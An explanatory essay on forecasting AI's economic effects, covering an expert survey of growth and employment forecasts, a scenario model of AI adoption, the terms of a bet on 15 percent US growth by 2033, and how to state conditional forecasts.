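For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only 3 percent of the experts contacted finished it, so their answers may not be representative.

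Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today, whether or not firms use it.

| Scenario | Freelance programming | Robots | Economists' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the jobs that take an expert a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all jobs that take an expert five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
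| Rapid | AI beats every freelance programmer | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The 14 percent figure is already somewhat out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about tenfold between the end of the survey and November.

The next table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, first overall and then on the assumption that AI progress is rapid.

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2045–49 |
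|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

People quote two figures from this survey for growth after rapid progress: the economists' median of 3.5 percent for 2045–49, and the "around 4%" in the paper's abstract, which is the forecast from experts in general by 2050. The economists were also very unsure, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

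The economists expect a larger change in employment. In January 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults had a job or were looking for one. Their overall forecast for 2050 is 58.3 percent, and their forecast if AI progresses rapidly is 55 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs, roughly half of the fall to 55 percent, to AI, and the rest to ageing and other trends.

In written comments, the economists most often attributed modest growth to slow adoption. Even if AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast is that people will use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours in 2030. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

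### What the experts disagree about

Cunningham argued in 2025 that the dispute over AI and growth is "about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that people who expect little growth mostly doubt that very capable AI is coming soon. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 by source. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 percent of the variation, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

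The individual answers show why the second number is so small. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But growth in the rapid scenario is only about 1 percentage point higher than in the other two, so raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds 0.13 points to expected growth. The economists' forecasts of growth within the rapid scenario differ much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

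The result therefore depends on economists expecting similar growth in every scenario. The same change in probability would raise expected growth by 3.7 points for someone who expects 30 percent growth after rapid progress. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so two people who chose it may have imagined very different machines. Karger and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics could instead be about AI, though they think the effect is small. The finding is good evidence of how economists differ from one another, but weaker on why they differ from people who expect explosive growth.

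### Whether 3.5 percent is too low

Cunningham considers the rapid scenario close to AGI, and so finds the growth forecast far too low. One reply is that the scenario covers only "most" tasks. Another is that adoption takes time. Slow adoption clearly matters for the 2025–29 forecast, which ends before the scenario's deadline, but it is less clear that it would still hold growth down in the late 2040s.

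The weak-link formula can be used to check a forecast. Suppose that in 2030 AI could supply half of all tasks without limit. With an elasticity of 0.5 and people staying in their current tasks, output could double. If the economy took 20 years to close half of the gap to that level, growth in 2045–49 would be about 1.3 percentage points above normal, or roughly 3.3 percent, which is close to the economists' answer.

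If AI could supply 90 percent of tasks, output could rise tenfold. Growth in the late 2040s would then be about 3.4 points above normal, after a boom in the early 2030s that added 19 points a year. The survey had no question about growth in the early 2030s, but the economists' median forecast for household income in 2050 is only 7 percent higher if AI progress is rapid than it is overall. They probably don't expect such a boom, then, unless they think nearly all of the gains will go to owners of capital.

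So 3.5 percent is reasonable if "most" means about half, but too low if it means nearly all. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, describes a rapid scenario in which robots do every task in automated factories. That sounds much more like nearly all, which favours Cunningham unless laws, energy or a few essential human tasks limit output. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently.

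### Anthropic's three scenarios

The economic model by Korinek and colleagues calculates growth from AI's abilities and use. The user chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, how often it works alone and how many new tasks appear for people. Two other inputs determine how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. Anyone can change the main assumptions in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an online version of the model.

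| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on them | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
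| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |

The growth rates are in logarithms, so 15.4 percent is about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms.

In the extreme scenario, AI affects about 80 percent of cognitive work and no physical work, so it need not meet the definition of cognitive AGI. Growth is fast because AI use spreads quickly and firms invest heavily, making the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and average wages are 10 percent higher. If firms found it harder to add capital, GDP would be only 21 percent higher, and average wages would be 9 percent lower. A year of explosive growth could therefore come from a very fast wave of automation and would not by itself support the threshold claim.

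The model leaves out robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises, political reactions, catastrophes and the drop in demand that could follow mass unemployment. AI speeds up research in the model, but the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce an explosion driven by research. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, so the scenarios are not forecasts. The extreme scenario shows what would have to happen for growth to reach 15 percent, and a forecaster still has to judge how likely that is.

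They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities and use, and put each complete set of answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, members of the public forecast GDP growth directly and gave 2.4 percent a year for 2025–29. The periods differ, and opinion may have changed between the surveys. But people may also expect a lot from AI without working out what that implies for GDP, which is a good reason to ask for the inputs as well as the result.

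The inputs can also give an earlier answer than GDP. Korinek told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two would show "how rapidly the technology diffuses through the economy". In mid-2026, AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. On the model's adoption curves, that share would reach the following levels:

| | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
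|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 7.5% | 30% |

A reading near 7 percent in early 2028 would be a sign that very fast growth could follow two years later. A reading near 2 percent would suggest that the extreme scenario is unlikely by 2030, though it might still happen later.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen that US growth would not become explosive by the end of 2033. Moll and Imas had already argued that double-digit growth would require five demanding assumptions. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which are a good model for any forecast about AI and growth.

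MacAskill's side wins if real (inflation-adjusted) GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. The figures come from an official Bureau of Economic Analysis series.

Measuring from the peak excludes a rebound from a recession. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 88 and then recovers to 103 within a year. It has grown 17 percent but is only 3 percent above the old peak, so MacAskill's side does not win.

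Under another clause, only human beings count toward the population. If statisticians ever added 100 million AI workers to a population of 340 million, measured output per person would fall by 23 percent even if production stayed the same, which would be enough to hide the growth the bet is about.

Under the terms, the bureau's third estimate decides the bet if growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 percent. Later revisions don't reopen it. A neutral arbiter rules if the data series ends or the result is unclear.

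The stakes imply a probability. MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000, so he breaks even if

*p* × 40,000 = (1 − *p*) × 10,000

which gives *p* = 20 percent. The other stakes have the same ratio. If both sides care only about the expected payment, MacAskill's side thinks explosive growth is more likely than 20 percent, and Moll's side thinks it is less likely. Neither has to believe the figure itself.

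The figure is also rough because money may be worth less to people in a booming economy. If a dollar were worth half as much to the winners after explosive growth, they would need a 33 percent chance of winning to break even. This matters less for MacAskill because his winnings would go to charity. The money is also not in escrow, so each side has to trust the other to pay.

The bet tests only one kind of break. MacAskill's side could lose even if GDP per person grew by 12 percent a year for three years, a total rise of 40 percent. It could also lose if AGI arrived in 2033 and growth exploded two years later. An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, quoted in *Explosive Growth Bet*, runs until 2043 and requires world output or world energy use to exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent. The energy condition is useful because it does not depend on how statisticians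 adjust prices for new products.

### Combining the probabilities

The chance that AGI causes explosive growth by a deadline is the product of two numbers:

chance of AGI in time × chance of explosive growth if AGI arrives in time

Whether AGI arrives "in time" depends partly on how quickly the economy adopts it. Suppose AGI that includes physical work makes potential output double every year, and the economy takes 20 years to close half of the gap between actual and potential output. Actual growth would then first pass 15 percent in the third year, so AGI would have to arrive by about the end of 2030 for MacAskill's side to win. If potential output grew by 20 percent a year with the same lag, even AGI that arrived today would be too late.

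The inputs in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| | AGI in time | 15% growth if AGI arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bet's odds | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Sceptical about both | 0.14 | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| Expects AGI, but not fast growth | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8% |
| Expects fast growth, but not AGI soon | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.8% |

The 0.14 in the second row is the economists' probability of rapid progress, although that scenario is not exactly AGI. Most of them would probably give less than the 0.1, since their typical forecast is only a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent in 2045–49.

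Other economists would choose very different numbers for the second column. In their debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance that growth would become explosive once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. Those figures don't account for the bet's deadline. Multiplying them by a 14 percent chance that such AI arrives in time gives 9 percent for Besiroglu and 1.4 to 2.8 percent for Clancy.

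The last two rows have the same product for opposite reasons. If a system passed the test for AGI, the forecast in the third row would barely change, but the one in the fourth row would rise to 90 percent. Publishing only the product hides this difference.

A complete forecast also includes the chance of explosive growth if AGI doesn't arrive, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. This chance matters most to people who think AGI is unlikely. If it were 1 percent, it would raise the first row from 20 to 20.5 percent and the second from 1.4 to about 2.3 percent.

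One bet will not settle which of two forecasters has the better model. Suppose they seem equally credible, and one gives explosive growth by 2033 a probability of 20 percent while the other gives 1.4 percent. If it happens, the probability that the first has the better model rises from 50 to 93 percent. If it doesn't, the probability that the second does rises only to 55 percent, because both expected that result. Forecasts of AI use in 2028 and 2030 would provide more chances to test both models.

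### Common errors

- Forecasters confuse levels with growth rates. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, rapid progress makes the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. That sounds explosive, but it takes only about 1 extra percentage point of growth a year.
- They leave AGI undefined. The survey's abstract describes AI that surpasses people on "many" tasks, while the main text has "most". Forecasters who understand the scenario differently would expect very different growth.
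- They give no date. "AGI will make growth explode" can never fail, because its author can always ask for more time. The forecast needs one deadline for AGI and another for growth.
- They never state the conditional forecast. Someone who predicts 2.5 percent growth may doubt that AGI is coming or doubt that it would matter, and nobody can tell which.

A forecast that avoids all four might look like this. The probabilities are again only illustrations:

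> There is a 10 percent chance that an AI system passes the 1,000-task test for AGI including physical work by December 31, 2030. If one does, there is a 40 percent chance that US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak by the end of 2033, on the terms of the August 2026 bet. If none does, the chance of the same growth is 1 percent. The overall chance of that growth is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 5 percent. There is a 15 percent chance that AI is involved in more than 6 percent of all US work at the start of 2028, measured by the method of Korinek and colleagues.

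The forecaster can then revise each number separately. Evidence that robots work well in ordinary homes would raise the first, and evidence that firms are adopting them within months would raise the second.
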